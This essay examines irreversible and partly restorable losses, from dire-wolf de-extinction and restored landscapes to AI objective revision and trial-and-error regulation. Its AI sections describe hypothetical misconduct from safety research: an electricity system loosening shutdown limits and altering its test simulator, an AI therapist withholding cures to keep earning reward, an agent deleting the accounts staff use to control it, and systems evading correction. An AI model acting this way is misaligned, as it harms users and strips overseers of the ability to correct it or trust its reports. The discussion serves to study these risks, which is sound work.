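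The time horizon for restoring dire wolves matters less than usual, because nobody alive has ever depended on them. For a species that vanished last year, it would matter a great deal whether a copy arrived before the plants and animals around it had adjusted to its absence.

Most of the argument is about how closely Colossal's animals must match dire wolves to count as a restoration. If they only need to look alike, the company may have come fairly close, although Gilbert doubts that dire wolves were white. If the animals must do what dire wolves did in the wild, the company has restored nothing. If they must descend from dire wolves, gene editing cannot meet the standard.

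The chance of restoring a species is better if someone froze its cells before it died out. Scientists cloned a bucardo, a kind of wild goat, by putting its genome into godats' egg cells. The kid died within minutes of birth, but it had a bucardo's genome, whereas Colossal's healthy wolves have a grey wolf's genome with a few changes.

### Would a perfect copy be enough?

Suppose a later company produces animals that no test can distinguish from dire wolves. We could still ask whether anything was missing, as Elliot did about landscapes.

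In Elliot's example, a company wants to mine sand dunes for rutile, a titanium ore. Everyone agrees that the dunes have value apart from their usefulness. The company promises to rebuild them afterwards and says that any loss of value will be temporary. It is relying on what Elliot calls the restoration thesis, the claim that creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying the original. Elliot grants, for the sake of argument, that the company could rebuild the dunes perfectly, but he still rejects the thesis.

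1. A thing's value can depend partly on how it came to exist, as well as on what it is like now.
2. Wild places have part of their value because they are natural, meaning that people have not shaped them and that they have an unbroken history.
3. A place that people have destroyed and rebuilt is not natural in this sense, however exact the copy.
4. So the rebuilt place lacks part of the value of the original.

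To support the first premise, Elliot imagines getting a Vermeer for his birthday and then learning that it is an exact replica of one that somebody destroyed. He also imagines treasuring a delicate carving until he discovers that its maker killed a person for the bone. Neither object has changed, but each turns out not to be the kind of thing he valued.

Elliot rejects the objection that two things that are exactly alike must be equally valuable, because it assumes what it needs to prove, that only an object's present qualities count. He also thinks the loss can exist without anyone noticing it. If a thief secretly swaps a real Vermeer for a perfect copy, the owner has lost something without knowing it. Similarly, a wilderness lover who mistakes a restored forest for an ancient one gets less than he wanted, though far more than he would get from a forest of plastic trees.

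The comparison with art is the weakest part of the case. A Vermeer's origin matters largely because the painting is someone's achievement, which a natural forest is not. Elliot anticipates this objection and answers with an example. He had long admired a stand of mountain ash, but he valued it less once he learned that people had planted it after a fire. This shows that knowledge affects how people judge landscapes, but not that his later judgement was better. Someone who thinks origins are irrelevant could reply that he should have gone on admiring the trees.

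With the second premise, Elliot doesn't claim that everything natural is good, since diseases are natural too. He also accepts that places can be natural to different degrees. Critics might say that a national park is artificial, because its boundaries and rules keep it wild. He answers that preventing damage, unlike repairing it, leaves the original in place.

Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects Elliot's analogy between restoration and forgery and argues that "malicious" restoration needs a separate moral assessment from other kinds. The mining company in Elliot's example offers to restore the dunes as an excuse for destroying them, whereas a group that cleans up a river somebody else polluted decades ago isn't excusing anything or passing off a fake. This distinction seems right, and it undermines the suggestion that restorers are forgers. Many restorers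 also work on damaged places where much of the original survives, which is more like cleaning a dirty Vermeer than copying one. But a good motive doesn't give a rebuilt place the history it lacks, so Elliot's conclusion can still hold without the analogy.

According to *“Faking Nature” Revisited*, Eric Katz went further than Elliot in his 1992 essay "The Big Lie". Alastair Gunn, by contrast, argued that people could in principle restore the full value of a damaged place as long as its distinctive species survived. Elliot (1994) replied that the species' survival was irrelevant, because a restored place would still not have evolved naturally.

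Elliot writes that a restored place can have great value, and that the value it lacks might not outweigh the benefits of a mine. He advises environmentalists to argue first that restorations fail in practice, since that argument works on people who don't care about a place's origins. The wetland studies provide some evidence for that argument.

### Goods with no equivalent

Elliot's argument helps to explain one of Sunstein's two readings of irreversibility. On this reading, people who call the loss of a species irreversible mean that something unique has gone for good and that nothing else is equivalent to it. Sunstein thinks this reading suits extinction, while the other, which concerns option value, best suits climate change.

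He calls such goods incommensurable, meaning that people don't value them on the same scale as money or as one another. Someone who thought a friendship, a beach or a species of tiger was interchangeable with a sum of money would misunderstand it. One of his examples, from the political theorist Robert Goodin, is a wild river that people value for its origins and history, so an artificial watercourse could not adequately replace it.

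Sunstein holds that people may sometimes trade a unique good for something else. A good can lack a substitute without being infinitely valuable. People love their children but take only some of the available precautions to protect them, and they will pay only a limited amount to save a species. Officials who must choose between a species and a hospital may choose the hospital, but they can't claim that building it cancels out the loss of the species.

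This reading gives officials little guidance, as Sunstein admits, and it concerns uniqueness rather than irreversibility. A unique thing has no substitute, which makes full compensation for its loss doubtful, but it may still be possible to restore. If thieves steal a unique painting and the police return it undamaged a week later, the owner has it back. A tonne of coal burned in a power station cannot be restored, but hardly anyone will mind, because another tonne would do as well.

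### Whether a residual loss is a small irreversible loss

A residual loss looks like a smaller strictly irreversible loss, because by definition it is what remains after everything restorable has been restored. On the replanted hillside, some things would then have come back and others would be gone forever, just as a house fire can destroy both replaceable furniture and irreplaceable letters. On this view, "partly restorable" is a label for events that cause several losses at once, some of them strictly irreversible, rather than a separate degree of loss.

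This is convincing for origin and continuity, which depend on facts about the past. No future technology can change the fact that people felled the forest, or make a laboratory's wolves descend from dire wolves, just as none can change the fact that the patient spent a night in pain.

It is less convincing for function and composition, because "as far as it can" usually means as far as present tools, a reasonable budget and people's patience allow. The carbon missing from a restored marsh may accumulate over another two centuries, and future gene editors may close much of the gap between a grey wolf and a dire wolf. Such residual losses are slow or prohibitively expensive to undo. Calling them strictly irreversible would repeat the mistake of the doctor who, in 2018, assumed that what the available equipment couldn't do was impossible.

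Calling the remaining loss "smaller" can also be wrong. The person whose grandparents are buried under the old trees still loses 91% of what mattered, even though the hillside is green again. The example also adds the weights together, but real losses often can't be added that way. If restorers bring back every part of a marsh except the one plant that holds its banks together, the next storm may wash the rest away. Restoration can even increase the loss, because a substitute may take the space the original needed. A plantation of fast-growing trees can shade out the seedlings of the old forest, which might have grown back if the company had planted nothing.

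## What the case for revising an AI's objective assumes about undoing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a mathematical model to argue that designers should revise an AI system's objective as it runs. The model doesn't allow for lasting damage, since the system can always restore anything valuable it uses up. The paper never lists this as an assumption, because it follows from how the model describes what is possible.

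### The model

The model describes the world by L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute the designer values. The designer's utility U(s) and a cost function C(s) both rise with every attribute. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, which reflects limited resources, and no attribute is below its minimum, bᵢ. Once the cost reaches 0, the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

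The designer can change the world only through the system, and gives it a proxy that includes J of the L attributes, where J < L. The system then moves through feasible states, by any route, until the proxy reaches its maximum.

By Theorem 1, if this process settles at a state s\*, every unmentioned attribute k is at its minimum (s\*ₖ = bₖ). If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

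Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this need not be a bad result, since the minimum might be tolerable. But their Theorem 2 shows, roughly, that if going far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, then utility ends below any given level, provided that an unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth finds this condition both too weak and too strong. Minimums may not be that low in practice, and the condition excludes every utility function with a floor, although proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth instead proposes Actual Balance, the condition that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Theorem 1 then implies that the system will end up making things worse. Neth's example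 is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department could accept publishing slightly less significant papers, but no number of papers would make up for having none that matter.

### Revising the proxy at intervals

The designer makes checks at a fixed interval δ, and at each one can keep the proxy, replace it or send an OFF signal. The OFF signal stops all further change but does not undo any earlier change.

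Frequent checks alone are not enough. According to Proposition 3, if the designer knows only that the system will raise the proxy, the best gain the designer can guarantee is zero, by sending OFF immediately. The system might raise a mentioned attribute at a rate of ε while lowering an unmentioned one at a rate of 1/ε. If ε is 0.001, it destroys a million units of the unmentioned attribute for every unit it adds to the mentioned one, and even a very early check would come too late.

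Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, meaning one that never moves to a state if it could score at least as well on the proxy while changing some attribute less and no attribute more. Such a system may still reduce diversity to increase revenue, but it won't do so without any gain.

The designer also needs to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

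or roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on that attribute. Theorem 3 tells the designer to mention the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, and to use as the proxy the true utility function with all other attributes fixed at their present levels. Near the current state, any efficient move that raises this proxy also raises true utility, because it shifts resources to where they do more good. (The theorem requires the J attributes to have strictly higher sensitivities than the rest, and U and C to be smooth, with U concave and C convex.)

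Proposition 4 repeats this step. If the system changes the world at a speed below ε, it can move at most εδ in the time δ between checks. If this keeps it within the region where Theorem 3 applies, utility rises during every interval. The guarantee lasts until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal. It also requires that the system not interfere with the designer's ability to change the proxy.

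Neth points out that designers use proxies because some attributes are difficult or impossible to measure, yet calculating sensitivities requires measuring all of them. He suggests the less demanding strategy of stopping the system when things start getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. For this, the designer needs to know only whether utility is rising or falling. But even that can be hard to tell, since harm may appear late or have some other cause.

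### Why every earlier state stays within reach

Proposition 4 guarantees improvement by preventing harmful steps, so it doesn't require anyone to undo anything. An attribute may fall, but only in exchange for a gain worth more at the time, so the world is better at each check than at the one before. This would be true even if the attribute could never rise again.

Repair becomes important when one of the conditions fails, for example because the interval was too long or the designer misjudged which attributes mattered most. Utility has then fallen, and the designer wants to restore the earlier state.

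In the model, the system can always return to an earlier state. The feasible set depends only on C and the minimums, which don't change with time or with what the system has done, so any state that was once feasible remains feasible. The system can get back to it by first lowering every attribute that is above its earlier level, then raising those that are below. Lowering attributes frees resources, and raising them uses no more than the earlier state did, so every step is feasible. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same lowering and raising in their proof of Theorem 2, though for a different purpose.) If the fish stock were an attribute in the model, a system that had caught the last breeding pair could restore the stock by fishing less.

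The model also leaves out lasting losses that are not strictly irreversible. Restoring an attribute takes only the resources it used before, so no restoration is prohibitively costly. The model doesn't make recovery any slower than destruction. Utility depends only on the present state, so once the fish return, the years without them no longer affect it.

The paper's Proposition 5 relies on this assumption more directly. It adds a further safeguard, which is that the system keeps all unmentioned attributes constant. If the designer mentions only the most and least sensitive attributes at each check, the world converges to the best feasible state. The proof assumes that whenever two sensitivities differ, the system can exchange some of one attribute for some of the other. If an attribute can't be raised again, that exchange may be impossible, and the process can stop short of the best state.

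### The recommender with one attribute stuck

In the paper's example of a system that ranks posts, utility is the sum of revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, and the squares of these four can total at most 100. The starting points and minimums below are illustrative and don't come from the paper.

Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, and that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, giving a utility of 16. An attribute at level x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x), which is 0.5 for the first pair and about 0.07 for the second, so the company is right to mention only revenue and engagement quality. If the system raises these two evenly at the expense of the other two, all four attributes reach 5 and utility reaches its maximum of 20. The four sensitivities are now equal, so the guarantee no longer applies and the company should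 send OFF. If it doesn't, utility falls back to 16 when revenue and engagement quality reach 7 and the other two fall to 1, and ends at 14.14 when diversity and well-being reach 0.

Now suppose the world is at 5, 5, 5, 5 and the company uses a proxy that mentions everything except well-being. (This state satisfies Neth's condition, because every state without well-being is worth less than 20.) Well-being falls to 0 before anyone notices, and the other three attributes rise to 5.77 each, for a utility of 17.32. The company then adds well-being to the objective. If well-being can return only to a level r, which is at most 5, the best attainable utility is

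r + √(3 × (100 − r²)).

| Highest level well-being can regain | Best level for each of the others | Best attainable utility | Share of the lost utility regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.00 | 20.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 5.51 | 19.52 | 82% |
| 1 | 5.74 | 18.23 | 34% |
| 0 | 5.77 | 17.32 | 0% |

If well-being can be fully restored, revising the objective regains everything that was lost. But if well-being is stuck at 0, the best attainable utility is 17.32, which the company already had, so even a system with a perfect new objective would change nothing.

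Partial restoration works surprisingly well here because the first few units of an attribute use few resources. The permanent loss is only 13% of the original utility because the example adds the attributes together, so extra revenue can partly make up for missing well-being. If the company instead valued the product of the four attributes, permanently losing well-being would reduce the total from 625 to 0, whatever happened to the other three.

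### Objectives that mention everything

Mentioning every attribute may not avoid the problem. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, extend the model to proxies that include everything the designer values but weigh the attributes wrongly. They consider the states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the designer would regard even one of these states as terrible, some proxy that mentions every attribute will lead a powerful enough optimizer to it.

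Suppose the recommender's proxy includes all four attributes but gives revenue a hundred times the weight of each of the others. The system will raise revenue to almost 10 and leave the other three at about 0.1, for a utility of 10.3. This is worse than leaving well-being out entirely. Designers who revise an objective may therefore have to correct its weights as well as add what is missing, and a wrong weight may be harder to spot than a missing attribute.

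Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but they don't prove that training is likely to produce them. They also worry that a very capable system could escape control without warning, or try to evade a correction. They suggest designs that don't maximize anything, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best one. Such systems might be easier to redirect once a mistake is discovered.

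### Objectives that are set only once

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to disaster. Their first baseline is the best expected result from behaviour chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. Such behaviour is usually useless but harmless; a robot acting at random, for example, would mostly fall over. The second baseline is the expected result when a highly capable system pursues an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. They define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between the two, and in their model catastrophes come from the system's competence.

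Marklund and colleagues' main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about the designer's wishes that a safe objective must contain. This minimum is the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and the other is 1/p, where p is the highest average chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. Because any single safe outcome may be unattainable, the objective has to cover enough alternatives for at least one to be possible. For an AI system that maintains software, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

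Those figures are guesses, and the conclusion depends on them. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the value that represents pursuing an unrelated objective is 0.01, and p is one in a million. The theorem's minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many phone photos. A safe objective might need far more, but the theorem doesn't show that the task is hopeless unless safe outcomes are extremely rare or particular outcomes are extremely hard to attain. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows outcomes in the same known group to share a value.

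In this model, the designer sets the objective before the system learns about its environment, and an "outcome" can be the entire future course of events. The model includes no later moves, so the question of whether a catastrophe can be undone never arises. Marklund and colleagues expect that continually updating the objective would help, because the designer could react to what the system does and the system could ask questions. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

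In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an electricity company rewards its AI system for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its software still passes. The company could easily correct the objective after a huge blackout, but that wouldn't undo the blackout. Altering the simulator also removes the warning that might have led the company to act sooner. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually fix any particular failure once they have identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

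They also prove that limiting a system's capabilities can make even a crude objective useful. For any amount of information above zero, some proxy containing no more than that amount does better than the harmless baseline at some level of optimization. The speed limit in Proposition 4 similarly keeps the system from going too far on an objective that is good only near the current state.

Irreversibility can also affect which mistakes a system makes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study objectives that reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. They find that even a slight reward for a step can be disastrous if the goal is hard to reach repeatedly but the system can stay at the step indefinitely. They describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. It earns reward whenever a patient resists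 a compulsion for a short time, and a cured patient would stop coming, so it never cures anyone. The provider would surely notice and fix this, but the system might then get stuck on a different step that needed its own fix. Even if each fix worked, patients would not get back the months they had spent in useless therapy.

### Learning when some mistakes are final

Research on trial-and-error machine learning often makes a similar assumption. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of the theory assumes a learner can recover from any error. They illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever. The learner has no way to tell which is which, and it can't try both because either choice is final.

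Some researchers avoid the problem by asking only whether the learner does as well as possible from its current state. By that standard, a learner that has entered Hell succeeds completely, because every action there is equally bad. Designers who revise an AI system's objective could make the same mistake if they compared each state only with the state at the last check. In the recommender example, once well-being is stuck at 0, the system already has the highest attainable utility, so designers would find nothing wrong at later checks.

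In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the learner consult a mentor before it acts. They judge it by its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, which is the product of the chances for each round. A system that is 99.9% safe in each of a thousand rounds has only a 37% chance of getting through them all. They prove that, in general, any learner either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn by standard methods, both the rate of questions and the learner's shortfall can approach zero. The 2025 paper extends this to learners that must also earn high rewards, provided that what they learn in one situation carries over to similar ones.

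When no mentor is available, a system might decline to act in unfamiliar situations. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies this approach for a system that already behaves well in familiar ones. The paper's guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of features needed to describe a situation grows, so it is most useful when few features are needed.

Another approach is to tell the system from the start that its objective may change. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), a human knows the true objective but reveals it only after the system has begun to act. The best plan balances the reward the system expects now against its ability to achieve a range of plausible objectives later. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) connects this result to attainable utility preservation, Alexander Turner's method for limiting side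 effects. Researchers had described that method as a repeated game in which the designer keeps correcting an imperfect objective.

This approach gives the system a reason to keep its options open, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that they stay open. A system that might later have to restore the fish stock would avoid catching the last breeding pair. But the approach protects only what the plausible objectives cover. If none of them depended on fish, the system would have no reason to spare the pair.

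## Which degrees of loss defeat correction after the fact

Revising an AI system's objective as its faults appear is one use of the correct-after-noticing strategy. Doctors use it when they adjust a dose, and governments when they amend a law. Its defenders usually say that they can correct mistakes later, which is true if five premises hold.

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone able to correct it remains.
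3. They can afford the correction.
4. Recovery outpaces new mistakes.
5. What returns is what people valued.

If all five conditions hold, people can act on an imperfect plan and expect to end up no worse off than they began, apart from the harm they suffer in the meantime. A city that changes its bus timetable can rely on all of them. Passengers complain within days, the transport office is still there to listen, and going back to the old timetable costs little and gives passengers exactly what they had before.

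Correcting a harm often requires working out what caused it, which can be hard. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, imagine a police department that puts more officers in the subway. Crime may then fall because of the economy or even the weather, or rise even though the officers helped. Evidence can also be slow to accumulate. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. Morone and Woodhouse conclude that ordinary trial and error works well only when errors are mild enough to bear and clear feedback comes fairly soon.

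Whether anyone notices a harm has little to do with whether it can be undone. A slow leak that a plumber could fix in ten minutes can ruin a house if nobody sees it. People also sometimes foresee an irreversible loss and prevent it.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the best-known account of why societies struggle to correct their technologies is the "dilemma of control" that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, change has become "costly and slow".

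His example was the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the harms were obvious, so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things too. A loss can therefore become harder to reverse while people wait to notice it, and a harm that was easy to undo in its first decade may be impractical to undo by its fifth.

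Collingridge thought that predicting the effects of a new technology was hopeless, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition. A decision is highly corrigible if "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and the mistake imposes only small costs, which people can eliminate quickly and at little expense. The definition assumes that somebody will be there to make the correction, and that eliminating the costs gives people back what they valued.

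Some features of a technology suggest in advance that mistakes will be hard to correct. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge looked for long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power and the American space shuttle, among other projects. A country with many small power stations can change course more easily than one with a few huge ones, though it gives up some economies of scale. When the cost of a correction was unknown, Collingridge favoured options with low fixed costs, because people lose less when they abandon them.

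He also described mistakes that produce evidence in their own favour. Energy planners who fear shortages assume that demand will grow quickly and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast appears correct. Someone watching only for shortages would never notice that the country had built too much.

Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without predicting the mistakes it is meant to correct. If people in 1908 couldn't foresee air pollution, they couldn't estimate the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes might also be rare or trivial, and then expensive flexibility would be a waste. Croy would settle for a society developing some easily corrected options, instead of requiring every technology to be corrigible.

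Croy is right that total ignorance can't justify any particular amount of spending. But people often know how reversible a loss would be without knowing how likely it is. The planner of a dam may have no idea whether it will wipe out a fish species that lives only in the river being dammed, but can be fairly sure that nobody could bring the species back. That is a good reason to move some of the fish to another river before building the dam, if doing so is cheap, but it isn't enough to decide whether to cancel the dam.

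### Which premise each degree breaks

The four degrees of loss cause trouble for different premises, so they call for different remedies.

| Degree of loss | Premise it breaks | What could still rescue the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly irreversible | Recovery outpaces new mistakes, and what returns is what people valued (nothing returns) | Only preventing the loss |
| Prohibitively costly | The people who remain can afford the correction | A richer payer or a cheaper method |
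| Slow-recovery | Recovery outpaces new mistakes, unless mistakes are rare | Fewer mistakes, or noticing them sooner |
| Partly restorable | What returns is what people valued | Caring only about the parts that return |

Correction after the fact can still work when recovery is slow. A forest that needs four hundred years to regrow can survive one mistake every thousand years. But slow recovery makes it less certain that someone able to correct the harm will remain, because somebody may have to keep loggers out for all four hundred years, and few governments have lasted that long.

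When a loss can be only partly restored, correction after the fact may work for some people and fail for others. Replanting a felled forest, for example, may be enough for a flood engineer but not for someone whose grandparents are buried under the old trees.

### The cost of a single mistake

In an invented example, a stock of 100 units, such as the fish in a bay, loses 5 units a year because of a mistake. Someone notices after four years, when 80 units are left, and stops the loss at once.

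The shortfall can be counted in unit-years, as with recovery debt, but here the count includes the years before the loss stopped. During the four years of decline, the stock is short by an average of 10 units, for 40 unit-years. If it then recovers at 5 units a year, recovery takes another four years and adds another 40, for a total of 80. If it recovers at 0.2 units a year, recovery takes a century and adds 1,000, for a total of 1,040. The total grows without limit if the stock never recovers, which adds 20 every year, or if it recovers quickly but stops at 95, which adds 5 every year after that.

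| What happens after the loss stops | Shortfall 20 years after the loss began | After 100 years | After 500 years | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers at 5 a year | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Recovers at 0.2 a year | 334 | 1,038 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| Recovers at 5 a year but stops at 95 | 143 | 543 | 2,543 | No limit |
| Never recovers | 360 | 1,960 | 9,960 | No limit |

The table has no separate row for losses that are prohibitively costly to reverse. Such a loss may belong in the first row if somebody pays to reverse it, and it belongs in the last row if nobody does.

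After twenty years, the slow recovery is almost as bad as no recovery. The stock that stops at 95 does much better at first, and its total shortfall doesn't overtake the slow recovery's until about two hundred years after the loss began. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations would therefore choose the small permanent loss over the long temporary one.

A loss that continues forever can still be finitely bad. With an annual discount factor of 0.97, a shortfall of 5 units every year forever counts the same as a shortfall of about 167 units this year.

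In this example, halving the time it takes to notice the mistake cuts the total shortfall to a quarter, provided that the stock recovers fully. If someone notices after one year instead of four, 95 units are left. Even at 0.2 units a year, the stock recovers in twenty-five years, with a total shortfall of 65 unit-years. That is less than the 80 unit-years for the fast recovery from a four-year mistake. If the stock never recovers, noticing after one year still leaves a permanent shortfall of 5 units, compared with 20 after four years.

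### When the mistakes keep coming

People who rely on correcting mistakes expect to make more than one. Suppose that a mistake removes 20 units from a stock of 100 at the start of each decade, and that the stock recovers at 0.2 units a year, so it regains only 2 before the next mistake. The first five mistakes leave it at 80, 62, 44, 26 and 8. It recovers to 10 before the sixth mistake, which removes the rest, fifty years after the first. The stock could have recovered completely from any one of these mistakes in a century. If the stock is a fish population, the final loss differs in degree from the earlier ones, because no fish remain to breed.

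The stock would have to recover at 2 units a year to keep up with the losses. Any slower rate only delays when it runs out, as long as each mistake removes the same amount. If each mistake instead removed a fifth of what was left, the stock would never run out, but would eventually settle between 8 and 10 units.

Small residual losses also add up. If each cycle of damage and restoration leaves the stock 5% below where it was before that cycle, about 49% of the original remains after fourteen cycles. An official who compared each restoration with the state just before the latest mistake would score all fourteen at 95%. The official would see that about half the stock was gone only by comparing it with the original baseline.

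This calculation assumes that each cycle of damage and restoration loses something new. If every restoration of a marsh fails to bring back the same rare plant, only the first cycle does lasting damage.

Even fully reversible mistakes may accumulate if they arrive faster than people can fix them. A repair team that fixes four faults a month while five new ones appear will have a backlog of forty-eight after four years, however easy each repair is. American regulators faced a similar problem with chemicals in the 1980s. Morone and Woodhouse report that companies were using more than sixty thousand chemicals, and researchers had adequately tested only about two thousand to see whether they caused cancer.

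### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

These examples assume that every mistake is the same size, but people can learn to make smaller ones. Suppose the losses are permanent and the first mistake removes 20 units from a stock of 100. If nobody learns, the fifth mistake exhausts the stock. If each mistake is half as large as the one before, the total loss never exceeds 40 units, so at least 60 remain. If each mistake is only a tenth smaller than the last, the seventh exhausts the stock. To keep the stock from ever running out, each mistake must be at least a fifth smaller than the one before.

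The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people learn mainly by making mistakes, and that trying to avoid all mistakes would make them less safe. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) argues that anyone who must know how a thing will turn out before trying it can never try anything new. That requirement would have ruled out the steam engine. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people use the first ones and find their faults.

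He also thought that too much precaution could weaken a society's ability to correct mistakes. People can imagine endless harms, and money spent guarding against all of them can't be spent dealing with the ones that happen. But he conceded that waiting for every danger to appear before acting would overload people's capacity to respond.

In "Anticipation Versus Resilience", a chapter of *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky contrasts anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, in which people cope with dangers that have already appeared. He considers resilience inferior "only under rather strict conditions", in which people know what will happen, when, to what extent and what to do about it, and then do it.

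Those conditions concern what people know about a danger and leave out whether anyone could undo the damage. A danger can be both poorly understood and irreversible, and Wildavsky's rule seems to work worst in such cases, because following it means waiting to respond to damage that nobody can repair. Reviewing the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short (1990) raises a similar worry that abuse of the biosphere may be approaching a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. Wildavsky is more accommodating in his 1979 letter, where he recommends guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they occur.

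Under Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice", a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks and some of them fail, which is why he accepted so many failures. Restaurants go bankrupt, for example, and the survivors learn what customers want. Wildavsky accepted that this works only if the failure of one part doesn't bring down its backups, and he recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses". Short objects that the rule treats the distribution of harm too lightly, since one group may suffer from the errors while another benefits from the lessons. The rule also can't justify risking the whole system, because nothing would be left to benefit.

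### Losing the ability to correct anything

Correction after the fact requires someone able to correct the harm, and such a person may remain after a loss of any of the four degrees. Whether anyone does depends on what people lose as well as on how hard the loss is to reverse.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to tidy its customers' files, and the agent deletes the only copy of someone's wedding photos. Nobody can repair that loss, but the staff can switch the agent off and protect everyone else's photos. Suppose instead that the agent deletes the accounts the staff use to control it. No customer has lost anything yet, but if the agent starts deleting photos, the staff can't stop it. Backups won't help either if the agent keeps deleting whatever the staff restore.

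After the first loss, people can still halt further harm, though they can't repair the harm already done. After the second, they can do neither. If nobody can stop the loss, the stock that loses 5 units a year will be gone after twenty years, however fast it could have recovered.

The guarantee that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove for revising an AI's objective excludes this possibility, because it holds only if the system does not interfere with the revisions. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* considers superintelligent AI and extraterrestrials much more powerful than humanity, and concludes that resilience is a less suitable response to both than to some other poorly understood threats. One likely reason is that resilience requires somebody who can still respond.

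Recovering the ability to correct things may also be quick, slow or impossible. If the company's staff get back into their accounts within an hour, they have lost little. The severity of a lockout depends on how much harm happens during it. Someone locked out in the fourth year of the stock's decline could still save half the stock by returning in the tenth year, but none of it by returning in the twenty-first.

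The ability to correct mistakes can also disappear gradually, through several losses that would not end it individually. A town that loses its topsoil may lose its farms and then its tax income, so that it can't afford to clean its water if it later becomes polluted.

### Whether one permanent loss can condemn the strategy

Correction after the fact may fail as a whole strategy only when the ability to correct is lost. Aviation supports this view. Every fatal crash causes strictly irreversible losses, and correction comes too late for the passengers who died. But investigators have learned from crashes, and flying has become much safer for later passengers as a result. Few people think that airlines should have waited to fly until they could guarantee that nobody would ever die.

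But a single permanent loss can be large enough to make trial and error a bad choice. In 1984, a chemical leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing several thousand people and injuring nearly two hundred thousand. Governments and chemical companies could still learn from the disaster and correct other mistakes, but that would be a poor reason to have relied on trial and error at the plant if ordinary precautions could have prevented the leak.

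As an invented example, suppose trial and error with a new technology would bring a country benefits worth 100 but has a one-in-ten chance of causing a permanent loss worth 2,000. The expected loss is 200, twice the benefit, so the country would do better to leave the technology alone. If precautions costing 60 would remove the risk, it should pay for them and go ahead, for a net gain of 40. The possible loss therefore rules out relying on trial and error alone, even though the country could still correct all its other mistakes afterwards.

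This conclusion is right about when trial and error stops working altogether, but wrong about when people should rely on it. A defender of trial and error could reply that a huge permanent loss is a reason to avoid the method only for the hazard that causes it. People could take precautions against that hazard and still learn from their mistakes everywhere else.

Regulators did something like this with recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. They made the possible errors bearable before proceeding by trial and error. In the mid-1970s, some scientists feared that the technique might create new epidemics. Morone and Woodhouse describe how the US National Institutes of Health banned six classes of experiments and required containment for the rest, so that any organism that escaped would be very unlikely to spread. Researchers then deliberately tested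 some of the worst possibilities. As the results came in, the agency gradually relaxed its rules, eventually dropping all the bans and most of the containment requirements.

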